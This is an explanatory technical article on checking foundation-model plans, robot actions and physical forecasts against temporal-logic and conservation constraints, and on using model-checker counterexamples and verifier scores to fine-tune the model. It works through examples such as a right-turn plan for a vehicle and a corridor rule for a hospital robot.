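# Checking Foundation-Model Outputs Against Physical and Logical Constraints, and Using the Results to Fine-Tune the Model

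## What is checked, and how checking leads to correction

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Such models now plan routes for vehicles, move robot arms, forecast the weather and draw flood maps from satellite images. Engineers can check a model's output against requirements set in advance, such as a traffic rule or the conservation of mass, and use the failures to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The work draws on formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves programs correct), robotics, the physical sciences and machine learning.

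In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked the language model Llama 2 7B how to turn right at a traffic light. It answered in five steps: watch the light, move forward on green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians on the right if nothing is coming, and turn if it is safe. One of their rules forbids a right turn while a car is coming from the left, and a program that searches every possible course of events found a case where the steps break it. While the vehicle checks for pedestrians, the light can go back to red and a car can arrive from the left. The steps don't include a second check, so the vehicle turns into the car's path. Yang and colleagues doubt that human inspection would catch this. After fine-tuning, the model's steps for the same turn satisfied every rule.

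### Plans, actions and fields

The five steps are a plan, a text that someone can read, store and check before anything moves. Programs can be read, stored and checked in the same way. In the running example from *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a household robot has to put a moka pot on the stove. A language model writes code that finds the pot in the camera image, chooses a grasp on the handle, and then lifts, moves, lowers and releases the pot. If the gripper misses the handle, an engineer can find the faulty line and change it.

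A vision-language-action model does the same job without written output. It turns camera images and an instruction directly into a stream of robot movements. The full sequence can't be inspected in advance, because each action depends on the camera images taken after the previous one. One robot can produce both written output and actions. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, describe foundation models used as perception modules, planners and direct controllers of movement.

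Forecasts and maps are physical fields, which are grids of numbers that give, for example, the temperature at each point of the atmosphere or the presence of water in each pixel. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report on such models for the US Department of Energy, describes fields with millions to trillions of values. Standard foundation models have no physical constraints built into their architecture, so a forecast can look plausible even if its total air mass or energy increases without a source. Checks on fields therefore focus more on conservation laws, behaviour at the boundaries and consistent units than on the order of events.

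### What a check consists of

Every check starts from a specification, a precise statement of what an output must or must not do. For plans and actions the requirement usually concerns order and time, and engineers write it in temporal logic, a formal language with a few operators that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, set out:

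- "Always" demands that something hold at every moment. The pan handle never sticks out over the edge of the stove.
- "Eventually" demands that something happen at least once, now or later. Whoever borrows the car fills the tank at some point.
- "Until" demands that one thing hold up to the moment when another occurs. Passengers keep their seat belts on until the car has parked, and the car does have to park: a journey that never ends breaks the rule.

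The operators can be combined, as in one of Yang and colleagues' traffic rules, which requires that always, if there is a pedestrian, the vehicle eventually stops. Because "eventually" has no deadline, a vehicle that stops two streets later still satisfies the rule. Signal temporal logic, an extension for measured quantities, adds time limits.

The check also needs a system model, which describes the environment and how it can change. For a traffic light with the three propositions "green", "yellow" and "red", there are eight combinations of true and false. Yang and colleagues keep the three in which exactly one colour shows and allow only the changes from red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model a "world model" and explains why most safety rules need one. A rule against injuring people, for example,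 is about outcomes, so checking an output against it requires a description of how the world responds to that output.

A verifier is any procedure that judges whether an output meets the specification. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier for robots as a mapping from a context and a candidate behaviour to a score. This definition covers a person watching a video, a few lines of code and a neural network. The program that caught the right turn was a model checker, a verifier that explores every behaviour the system model allows. It either confirms that the specification holds or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that violates it. The counterexample is often more useful to an engineer than the verdict alone because it shows how the failure happens.

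In this setting, misalignment means a gap between what an output does and what the specification requires. The term implies nothing about a model's motives, and the model is not always at fault. Li and colleagues report that, of 413 failed episodes of one robot-programming agent, 79 had a success criterion that the instruction never stated, and 19 had a check that contradicted the instruction.

### The check-and-correct loop

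Engineers state the constraints, have the model generate many outputs, check each one with the verifier, fine-tune the model on the results, and test it again. In the driving study, the constraints were 15 traffic rules. Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each driving task, counted how many rules each answer satisfied, and fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 pairs in which one answer satisfied more rules than the other. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%. They repeated the check at intervals during training, on both training tasks and tasks the model had not trained on.

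That last step is easy to neglect. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine all its behaviour, so correcting one behaviour can make another worse. The National Academies want requalification after any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating conditions. A model that fails under some range of conditions is limited to an advisory or exploratory role there until retraining, or combining it with conventional physics software, restores its accuracy.

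Three training methods recur, and the choice among them depends largely on what the verifier returns.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A verifier can supply the examples by passing only correct outputs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as imitation of a fixed demonstration, so it does not use failed outputs.

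Direct preference optimization (DPO) does use failures. It takes two outputs for the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one. It needs no separate model of what counts as good, and in the driving study, the number of rules each output satisfied was enough to rank a pair.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024), the model generates several outputs for one prompt and the verifier scores them. Training then makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. A group whose outputs all get the same score provides no training signal, and *SLoSa* (2026), a method for training small models to plan robot tasks, marks such groups as inactive.

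This differs from catching bad outputs one at a time. A system can reject a faulty plan and ask for another, or it can use a shield, a component that replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. Neither changes the model's weights, so the same situation can produce the same mistake again. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) points out that a shield's check at every step takes time, and that the replacement action may be safe but poor for the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of software agents that carry out transactions. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated this study.

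Kim and colleagues raise the opposite concern. Even a well-trained model encounters situations it has never seen, and if safety exists only in its weights, nothing stops a bad decision from reaching the motors. The two concerns are compatible, since retraining makes bad outputs rarer and a shield deals with some of those that remain.

### What a "pass" is worth

The strongest kind of pass is a proof, which covers every case the system model allows. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, contrast testing, which verifies one input, with proof, which covers all the inputs in a region. But a proof holds only relative to the specification and the system model. The driving proofs assume that every action succeeds, so that a vehicle told to stop does stop. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account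 for such errors. If the system model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this lower bound is about 90%.

Tests can support a statistical bound instead. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles (at 95% confidence, the upper bound is closer to three). This requires no model of the system, but the conditions of use have to match the test conditions. As an example of a mismatch, they describe human drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Training a policy against the verifier can also cause a mismatch, because it changes the distribution of cases. Wan and colleagues describe bounds that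 engineers calibrate on held-out cases, and these hold only while later cases come from the same distribution.

An even weaker check is a learned judgement, in which a neural network judges from images or video whether the robot succeeded. How far it can be trusted depends on its measured error rate, and Li and colleagues collect several such measurements. On FailBench, a set of robot manipulation attempts, the best of 13 detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks with a lot of physical contact, none exceeded 0.60. The errors tend to be false passes, the more dangerous kind, and one judge passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Other judges do much better. One agreed with the true outcome at 93% of 90 checkpoints, though all of its errors were also false passes.

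People use learned judges anyway because they are inexpensive, need only a camera, and work on tasks that have no written rules. Wan and colleagues found across about 150 robot verifiers that high scores are less informative about the task when the verdict is easier to obtain.

### Why proofs do not reach the whole model

Proving once that the model is safe would be better than checking its outputs indefinitely. This is possible for small networks but can become much harder as they grow. Many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or output zero. A verifier that must always reach an answer may have to consider the combinations of on and off units, and each added unit doubles the number of combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

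Some methods take shortcuts that make them less precise. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, where one unit computes their sum and another their difference. Adding the two results gives twice the first input, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each unit ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs, so it returns a range of −4 to 4. Over many layers, this excess can grow until the method can only return "unknown". Tighter methods need more memory, and a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs already takes about 4 gigabytes for its weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification becomes difficult in practice for networks of more than a few million neurons.

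Language models are also hard to check because they accept so many different inputs. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes, and a verifier that can only query the model would in the worst case have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

One way around this problem is to verify only a small part of the system. Corsi and colleagues let a foundation model interpret the camera image and the instruction, but a network with two layers of 32 units makes the final choice of action. This small network also receives safety readings such as laser distances. They then search for regions of those readings in which the small network acts safely whatever the foundation model passes to it, including hallucinations. The search is partly statistical, so a small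 fraction of a certified region may be unsafe, within known limits. With a shield for the remaining regions, their robots committed no safety violations in three simulated settings. The method covers only hazards that the safety readings can express. Laser distances, for example, can reveal an imminent collision but not that the gripper is holding a soft toy over a hot stove.

The alternative is to check each output by proof, as in the right-turn case. A proof about one plan doesn't cover the next plan the model writes, so even when every verdict is a proof, engineers have only statistical evidence about the retrained model as a whole.

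### Why physical uses are different

Programmers run a faulty program in isolation, read the error and restore the previous version. Li and colleagues observe that version control can restore a program but not a robot's surroundings. They cite a test in which the model GPT-6 Astra wrote code for simulated robots using only the robots' sensors. Letting it return to saved states without limit raised its success rate from 28% to 53%. Real hardware has no saved states, so a dropped pot stays broken. Halting is not always safe either, since a drone that stops its motors falls. Forecasts and maps do harm less directly, through the decisions people base on them, but correcting a flood forecast after the flood is still too late to warn a town.

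A rehearsal gives only an estimate of what will happen. In one set of eight tasks that Li and colleagues report, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of the scenes and in 62 of 80 on the real robot. The gap can be much larger. For a robot that inserts an endoscope, a replay of recorded data appeared to support one combination of controllers, but that combination failed all 16 attempts on the physical system, each of which ended in an emergency stop.

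For high-consequence uses such as power grids and fusion control, the National Academies recommend testing the model in stages. It runs first in a detailed simulator, then on the actual control hardware, and finally in "shadow mode", where it runs in the live environment and operators log its outputs without acting on them.

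## Writing the constraints in a form that can be checked

To put a hazard such as "the robot might hurt someone" in a form a program can check, engineers first turn it into a plain rule, then replace the rule's words with quantities they can measure, and finally write a formula or a tolerance.

### From a hazard to a formula

Suppose the hazard is a hospital delivery robot running into a person, and the rule is "keep at least 2 metres from people while moving". Logic alone can't justify the choice of 2 metres, which depends on the robot's stopping distance. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts within half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.9 metres to stop. Two metres is therefore enough if the person stands still, but not if they are walking towards the robot.

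The words need decisions too. The distance could start at the robot's centre or at its outer edge. "Moving" can't mean any speed above zero, because sensor noise would then make a parked robot count as moving. Say the engineers settle on two measurements: d, the distance in metres from the robot's outer edge to the nearest detected person, and v, the speed of its wheels in metres per second. The robot counts as moving when v is above 0.05. Conditions such as "v > 0.05" and "d ≥ 2", which are true or false at each moment, are predicates. With an arrow for "if … then", the rule becomes:

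always (v > 0.05 → d ≥ 2)

### What each language can express

Linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express a distance such as 2 metres directly. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines LTL over infinite sequences of steps, with a labelling function that assigns to each state the propositions that hold there. The 2-metre limit therefore has to be represented by a proposition such as "person_near", and checking the formula is reliable only if the code correctly computes whether that proposition is true.

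Dantas and colleagues define plan safety with the finite-trace form of LTL because plans end. This form uses the same symbols as standard LTL, but the meaning of a formula can change. For example, "always eventually at the charger" makes the robot return again and again over an endless run, but over a finite plan it requires only that the robot be at the charger at the last step.

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express rules such as "whenever a person comes within 3 metres, slow to below 0.3 metres per second within half a second". To express the same rule, plain LTL needs a fixed time step and a proposition for each threshold.

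The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes the actions available to a planner and the goal it has to reach. Its third version, PDDL3, adds trajectory constraints, which restrict the states a plan passes through. They include "always", "sometime", "at-most-once", "sometime-before" and "within", which sets a deadline. A planner can use these constraints directly while it searches, and engineers can mark some as preferences, which a plan can break for a penalty. Unlike the operators of LTL, the constraints can't be nested inside one another.

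A constraint on a physical field usually needs an equation and a tolerance. If a forecast has 30 million cubic metres of water entering a reservoir in a day and 20 million leaving, storage should rise by 10 million. A predicted rise of 12 million leaves a residual of 2 million, so the output fails if the tolerance is 0.5 million. Engineers can base the tolerance on the residuals of a trusted conventional simulation, since rounding and coarse grids produce some imbalance even in good results.

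| Language | What it describes | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Endless sequences of true-or-false propositions | always (moving → not person_near) | No distances or seconds |
| Finite-trace LTL | The same, for sequences that end | eventually (delivered and next at_charger) | No distances or seconds |
| STL | Measured signals over time | always (v > 0.05 → d ≥ 2) | Needs a signal for everything it mentions |
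| PDDL3 constraints | States along a plan | sometime-before (delivered) (door_open) | No nesting |
| Equation with tolerance | Numbers in a field | inflow − outflow − storage change within ±0.5 million m³ | No order of events |

The forms can be combined. For example, if a program computes the residual at every time step, a signal temporal logic (STL) formula can require that the residual always stay within tolerance.

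### Measuring the margin

STL can also measure how far a signal is from breaking or meeting a rule. This number is called robustness, and it is calculated from the margin of each predicate. For example, the margin of "d ≥ 2" is d − 2. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives the robustness of "always x > 3" as the minimum of x − 3 over all steps. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) gives the calculation for "A until B". For each possible time for B, it takes the smaller of B's margin at that time and A's smallest margin before it. The robustness is the largest of these values.

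"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so at each step the corridor rule takes the larger of 0.05 − v and d − 2. Here is a five-step trace:

| Step | d (m) | d − 2 | v (m/s) | 0.05 − v | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.80 | −0.75 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.55 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.4 |

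For the simpler rule "always d ≥ 2", the robustness is the minimum of the third column, −0.2, because the robot was 20 centimetres too close at step 4. For the full rule, it is the minimum of the last column, 0.05, because the robot had stopped by step 4. If the robot had still been moving at 0.3 metres per second, the robustness for the full rule would also be −0.2.

The signal satisfies the rule if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative, while *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) leaves zero undecided. The 0.05 above is a speed and the −0.2 is a distance, so comparing their sizes makes sense only after dividing each by a typical value for that quantity. The minimum also depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes too close once can score the same as one that stays too close throughout.

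Robustness can be used to allow for measurement error. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) defines a stricter version of a formula, with robustness lower than the original's by a chosen amount. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, the engineers check "always d ≥ 2.1" instead of "always d ≥ 2". A pass then means that the true distance was at least 2 metres at every sampled moment.

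### Translating plain language automatically

Few of the people who know the hazards can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate plain-language instructions into formulas. The model usually also receives a list of permitted propositions and some examples. A parser can confirm that the formula is grammatical, but it is harder to check that the formula means the same thing as the instruction. In benchmarks, a program compares the model's formula with a reference formula, but a new instruction wouldn't have one.

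Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if exactly the same sequences satisfy it and the reference. Claude Opus 5.5 got 97.2% right on commands for a mine rover, 91.0% on instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects, and 74.0% on deeply nested formulas. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of it on each. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) likewise reports that success falls as formulas get larger and more nested, and that the length of the English sentence has a less consistent effect.

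Schön and colleagues' own translator uses a small classifier and fixed templates instead of generating text. For "visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the classifier predicts whether the instruction includes a place to visit, whether it includes a place to avoid, and which place is which. The templates turn these predictions into a formula, so the result is always grammatical. The translator scored 95.4% on the rover commands and ran in about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. It builds nested formulas one level at a time and scored 66.3% on them.

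The mistakes tend to look plausible. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often reversed the "if … then" in one of its requirements. Reversing the corridor rule gives "whenever people are at least 2 metres away, the robot moves", which allows the robot to hit anyone who comes closer. *ReasonSTL* (2026) reports some formulas that left part of a rule outside the "always", and others that treated "surges past 75 amperes" as the moment of crossing rather than as any current above 75. In tests of older models, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found grammatical formulas that used undefined propositions.

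#### Abstaining when unsure: SCP-NL2TL

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add a layer that decides whether to release a formula or withhold it. It first screens out instructions that are unlike those it knows. After translation, it computes two scores:

- A language model turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning.
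- The translator repeats its work five times, and the score reflects how many of the five formulas are equivalent.

The system averages the two and releases the formula if the result is below a threshold. The threshold comes from examples with known answers, by a method related to conformal prediction. With 200 examples and a risk limit of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong formulas, since (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10%.

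In one case, the instruction was "On condition that (prop_1), then (prop_2)", and this had to hold always "for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator applied the interval to the whole rule, but in the reference formula the interval starts each time prop_1 occurs. The judge gave the time limits 40 out of 100, and the system withheld the formula. The English is ambiguous, and a careful person could have made the same choice. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in the benchmark with conflicting reference formulas, so some of the measured errors are due to ambiguous instructions.

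The translator, GPT-5.2, got between 42% and 55% of the STL instructions wrong, depending on difficulty. With the 10% risk budget, the system accepted 34.7% of all instructions. The budget limits wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, including those the system withholds. If 10% of all instructions lead to a wrong formula that the system accepts, then about 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong, not 10%.

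The scores are the weak point, since 37.5% of translations were wrong even when the repeated translations agreed. On LTL, where GPT-5.2 was wrong at least half the time, the system could not meet the 10% budget when calibrated on all difficulty levels together, so it withheld everything. Like other calibrated bounds, this one can fail when the inputs change. A threshold set on the hardest STL instructions and used on the middle group let through wrong formulas for 15.1% of instructions, and the screening step did not reduce this. Better translators would help, because a system whose raw error rate is already below the budget can accept nearly everything.

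#### Repairing formulas: AutoSafeLTL

An unsafe request remains unsafe when it is translated accurately into logic. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, which therefore checks each translated driving task against a set of base safety rules. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model writes the formula, and GPT-4 matches its propositions to those in the rules, for example by renaming "go_straight_500m" to "straight_500m". The system then converts the task and the rules into automata, which are state machines that accept only and all the sequences satisfying a formula. The task passes if every sequence it allows also satisfies the rules. If not, the check returns a counterexample, GPT-4 explains it, and the smaller model rewrites the formula.

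Of the first drafts for 300 navigation tasks, 98% broke the base rules. None did after repair, which took an average of 4.3 rounds according to the tables and 5.7 according to the text. Because the system only releases formulas that pass the check, this result matters less than whether the formulas still describe the tasks. The fully trained model's initial translations were 93.6% accurate. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, consistency with the user's objectives was 91.1%, down from 94.7% after the first training stage.

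Even in the worked example, the repaired formula doesn't require the car to follow the route. The task begins with 200 metres straight ahead, but the clause for this step is satisfied if the car eventually drives the 200 metres or never does, which is true of every journey. The remaining route instructions apply only if the car turns right onto Maple Street, so a car that never turns right satisfies them too. The inclusion check can't detect this. It would even pass a formula that no sequence can satisfy, since such a formula allows nothing that breaks the rules.

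### Well formed and still wrong

People make the same kinds of mistake. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked for a formula saying that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote "eventually, within 30 seconds, (speed > 100 → always, for 20 seconds, speed > 100)". The arrow should have been an "and", because every car satisfies the formula as written. If a car's speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as a parked car's is, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the car has met the 20-second condition, so the formula holds then too.

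A solver can find such errors before any test by checking whether some behaviour satisfies the formula and whether some behaviour violates it. If either answer is no, the formula is useless. Dokhanchi and colleagues also replace individual predicates with "false" to find parts that don't affect the formula's meaning. Of 87 formulas that users had built with a graphical tool, 5 were impossible or always true, 9 more contained a redundant condition and another 5 had a part with no effect. The other 68 passed, but passing doesn't show that a formula matches what its author meant. The checks can also be slow, and one formula took 11 hours.

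A correct formula can pass a test only because its condition never arose. For example, "Whenever a person comes within 3 metres, slow down" holds in every test in an empty corridor. A second check on each passing trace can catch this by testing whether the condition ever became true during the period in which the rule applies. If it never did, the trace is no evidence that the robot slows down.

A robot can satisfy the corridor rule by never leaving its charger. Engineers can test for this by running the specification on a recording of a stationary robot. If the recording passes, they need to add a requirement for progress, such as "eventually, within 10 minutes, delivered". Dantas and colleagues get the same effect with the safe success rate, which counts only tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely, so a stationary robot scores zero.

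A solver can also check whether rules conflict by looking for a behaviour that satisfies all of them, though *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes doing this efficiently for sets of STL requirements as an important open problem. Even if the solver finds such a behaviour, the rules may still conflict in some situations. Suppose a robot must stop when a person is near, and a fire regulation adds "always keep moving in a doorway". The robot can follow both rules as long as it avoids doorways or nobody comes near it there. To find the conflict, the engineers add to the query that the robot is in a doorway and a person is 1 metre away. Now no behaviour satisfies the query, and since the robot can't prevent people from walking up to it, one of the rules needs an exception.

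The corridor rule measures wheel speed, so a parked robot can swing its arm into someone without breaking the rule. Reading the formula is a poor way to notice such gaps. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of STL rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Winning required both avoiding opponents and bringing back the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They did worst on rules that still allowed the team to lose, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference.

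Concrete accidents make a better test. The engineers write down traces of the harm they want to prevent, using incident reports and their own list of hazards, and confirm that the specification rejects each one. Given a system model, a solver can also search for a behaviour that obeys every rule and still ends in a collision. Both methods need the right measurements. If the recording contains only d and v, no formula can distinguish the accident with the arm from a robot parked safely beside a visitor until someone adds the arm's speed.

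## Checking a plan before it is carried out

Engineers can check a written plan in full before anything moves. The method depends mainly on whether the world changes by itself. At an intersection, lights and traffic change while the vehicle carries out its plan, so engineers use model checking, which searches every course of events that a system model allows. When the robot is the only thing that causes changes, as when it moves boxes around an otherwise empty building, a program can step through the plan's actions one by one, which planning researchers call plan validation.

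### Turning text into an automaton

A model checker can't process English, so the plan needs a fixed vocabulary. In the driving study, Yang and colleagues allow ten propositions, such as "green traffic light" and "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. After Llama 2 has written its five steps for the right turn, they prompt it again to rephrase the steps in these terms. The last step changes from turning if it is safe to turning if there is no pedestrian at the right.

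The rephrasing changes the meaning. A driver told to turn "if it is safe" would probably look left again, but the rephrased step leaves cars out. That omission is part of the cause of the violation described below. Yang and colleagues accept that rephrasing can introduce mistakes, and one aim of their fine-tuning is to make the model write steps that are easier to rephrase correctly.

The next stage converts the steps into a finite state automaton, which is a set of states with arrows between them. Each arrow has a condition and an action. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, introduced the algorithm for this, GLM2FSA. It creates one state for each step and a final state for the end of the plan. A parser then picks out the verb phrases and a few keywords, which determine the arrows:

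- A step without a keyword gets one arrow, which carries out the action and leads to the next step.
- "If" creates two arrows. When the condition holds, the vehicle acts and moves on. Otherwise it does nothing and tests again.
- "Wait" and "after" also hold the vehicle at a step until the condition is true.
- "Until" repeats an action while the condition is false and then moves on.
- The number of another step creates an arrow to that step.

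For the right turn, the result is this controller:

| State | Condition | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | none | observe the light | q1 |
| q1 | light is green | go straight | q2 |
| q1 | light is not green | none | q1 |
| q2 | none | observe the road to the left | q3 |
| q3 | no car from the left | check for pedestrians at the right | q4 |
| q3 | car from the left | none | q3 |
| q4 | no pedestrian at the right | turn right | q5 |
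| q4 | pedestrian at the right | none | q4 |

The controller's only memory is its current state. It tests each condition against the scene at that moment, and after it reaches q4, none of the remaining arrows has a condition about cars.

### Searching for a violation

The system model for this intersection has five scenes. The light is green in three of them: one with nothing else of note, one with a pedestrian at the right, and one with either an oncoming car or a pedestrian at the left. The light is not green in the other two, one with a car from the left and one without. Arrows between the scenes show which changes can happen.

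The model checker combines the controller with the system model into a product automaton. Each state (p, q) of the product pairs a scene p with a controller state q, so there are 5 × 6 = 30 states. The product can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) if the system model allows p to change into p′ and the controller has an arrow from q to q′ whose condition is true in scene p. The product contains every run that the plan and the road can produce together, starting from q0 in any of the five scenes.

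The rule for right turns is:

always ((car_from_left or pedestrian_at_right) → not turn_right)

Yang and colleagues give the rule correctly in their appendix, but the version in the main text lacks the outer brackets and amounts to "always not turn_right, or not (car_from_left or pedestrian_at_right)". By the usual convention, "always" there applies only to "not turn_right", and the rest of the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. Any run that starts on a clear road would therefore satisfy the formula, even if it ends in a collision.

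A single moment is enough to show a breach of the correct rule, so the checker only has to visit every pair it can reach and look for an arrow on which the vehicle turns right while a car or pedestrian is there. Rules with "eventually" take more work. A vehicle breaks "always, if there is a pedestrian, eventually stop" only by never stopping after a pedestrian appears, so the checker looks for a loop in which the vehicle can continue forever without stopping.

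For the right turn, the model checker NuSMV returned a counterexample that starts when the vehicle has already reached q3:

| Moment | Scene | State | Condition tested | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green light, no car from the left | q3 | no car from the left: true | check for pedestrians |
| 2 | light no longer green, car from the left | q4 | no pedestrian at the right: true | turn right |

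Each test is accurate when the vehicle runs it, but the plan fails because the result about cars is out of date by the time the vehicle turns.

### The repaired controller

After fine-tuning, the model wrote three steps: observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian at the right, and turn right if neither is there. In the automaton, the last step is a single arrow with the condition "no car from the left and no pedestrian at the right" and the action "turn right". If either is present, the vehicle waits and checks for both again. The scene can't change between the check and the turn because both are part of the same arrow. Yang and colleagues report that this controller satisfies all 15 rules.

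The plan still lets the vehicle turn right on red whenever the way is clear, because the vehicle observes the light but no arrow depends on its colour. None of the 15 rules forbids this. One bans a right turn without a green light only if a car is coming from the left. Another requires the vehicle to stop eventually when the light is not green, but it can do so after the turn. Most US states allow a right turn on red after a full stop, and many other countries don't, so a plan that passes the check could make a turn that is legal in one place and illegal in another.

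Whether the repaired controller passes also depends on timing. The NuSMV code that Yang and colleagues print chooses the next action from the current scene and allows a car to arrive in between. Taken literally, the code lets even the repaired controller break the rule. A real turn takes several seconds, so assuming a delay is more realistic than assuming none. Engineers can model this delay by splitting the turn into a beginning and a continuation, each with its own test for cars. The vehicle then needs a way to abandon a turn it has started.

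### How the number of states grows

Each added proposition doubles the number of possible scenes. The ten propositions in the driving study give 1,024 scenes, 20 would give about a million, and 30 about a billion. If any scene can follow any other, the number of arrows is the square of the number of scenes, or about a million for ten propositions.

Yang and colleagues keep their models small by including only the changes that can happen according to an expert or a manual. They note that allowing every change is more cautious because it leaves nothing out, but the check then takes much more computation. Since the larger model contains every run of the smaller one, a plan that passes on the larger model also passes on the smaller. But the larger model can cause false alarms, where a checker may reject a good plan because of a scene that can't occur, such as a light that is red and green at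 once. False alarms affect rules about progress most. In a model that allows everything, cars can keep coming from the left forever, so no careful plan satisfies "eventually turn right". Engineers then have to add the assumption that the road clears at some point.

NuSMV can also describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them one at a time. Another option is bounded model checking, which *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes. The checker writes "there is a run of k steps that breaks the rule" as one large logical formula and gives it to a solver. If the solver finds no such run, the plan may still break the rule at step k + 1. These techniques help, but none removes the worst-case growth, and Dantas and colleagues list scalability as an open problem in verifying agents' plans.

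### Combining programs that passed separately

Another way to limit the work is to check short programs before joining them. Suppose a robot has ten basic manoeuvres, each written as a short program. There are 100,000 ways to string five of them together, but only ten programs and 100 possible joins between one program and the next. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions under which checking the parts is supposed to be enough.

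GPT-4o mini wrote the robot programs. The conversion to an automaton resembles GLM2FSA, except that it starts from the program's syntax tree and uses fixed rules to translate constructs such as "if" and "while". It can't handle a construct that has no rule. The programs don't need rephrasing because functions such as "pedestrian_observed()" already correspond to propositions.

The errors are similar to the one in the right-turn example. In one program, the robot stops for a pedestrian and then drives on without checking whether another has arrived. In another, the robot must fetch a backpack and may ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are in the room. The checker found a case in which someone takes the backpack and answers no, and the robot then asks the next person about the backpack even though it is no longer in the room.

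The composition theorem covers safety rules, meaning rules whose every breach shows up within a finite run. "Always stay 2 metres away" is one. "Eventually deliver" isn't, because at any point the robot might still deliver later. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Each program satisfies the rule by itself.
2. The join is safe. After any history without a breach, adding the state in which the first program hands over and the state in which the second begins must not create one.

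The second assumption is easy to overlook because Yang and colleagues also summarise the result as safe parts making a safe whole. For example, one of their rules is that the robot must not send a drive command in the step after it sees a pedestrian. If one program ends just as a pedestrian appears and the next begins with a drive command, each program passes the check on its own, but running them in sequence breaks the rule.

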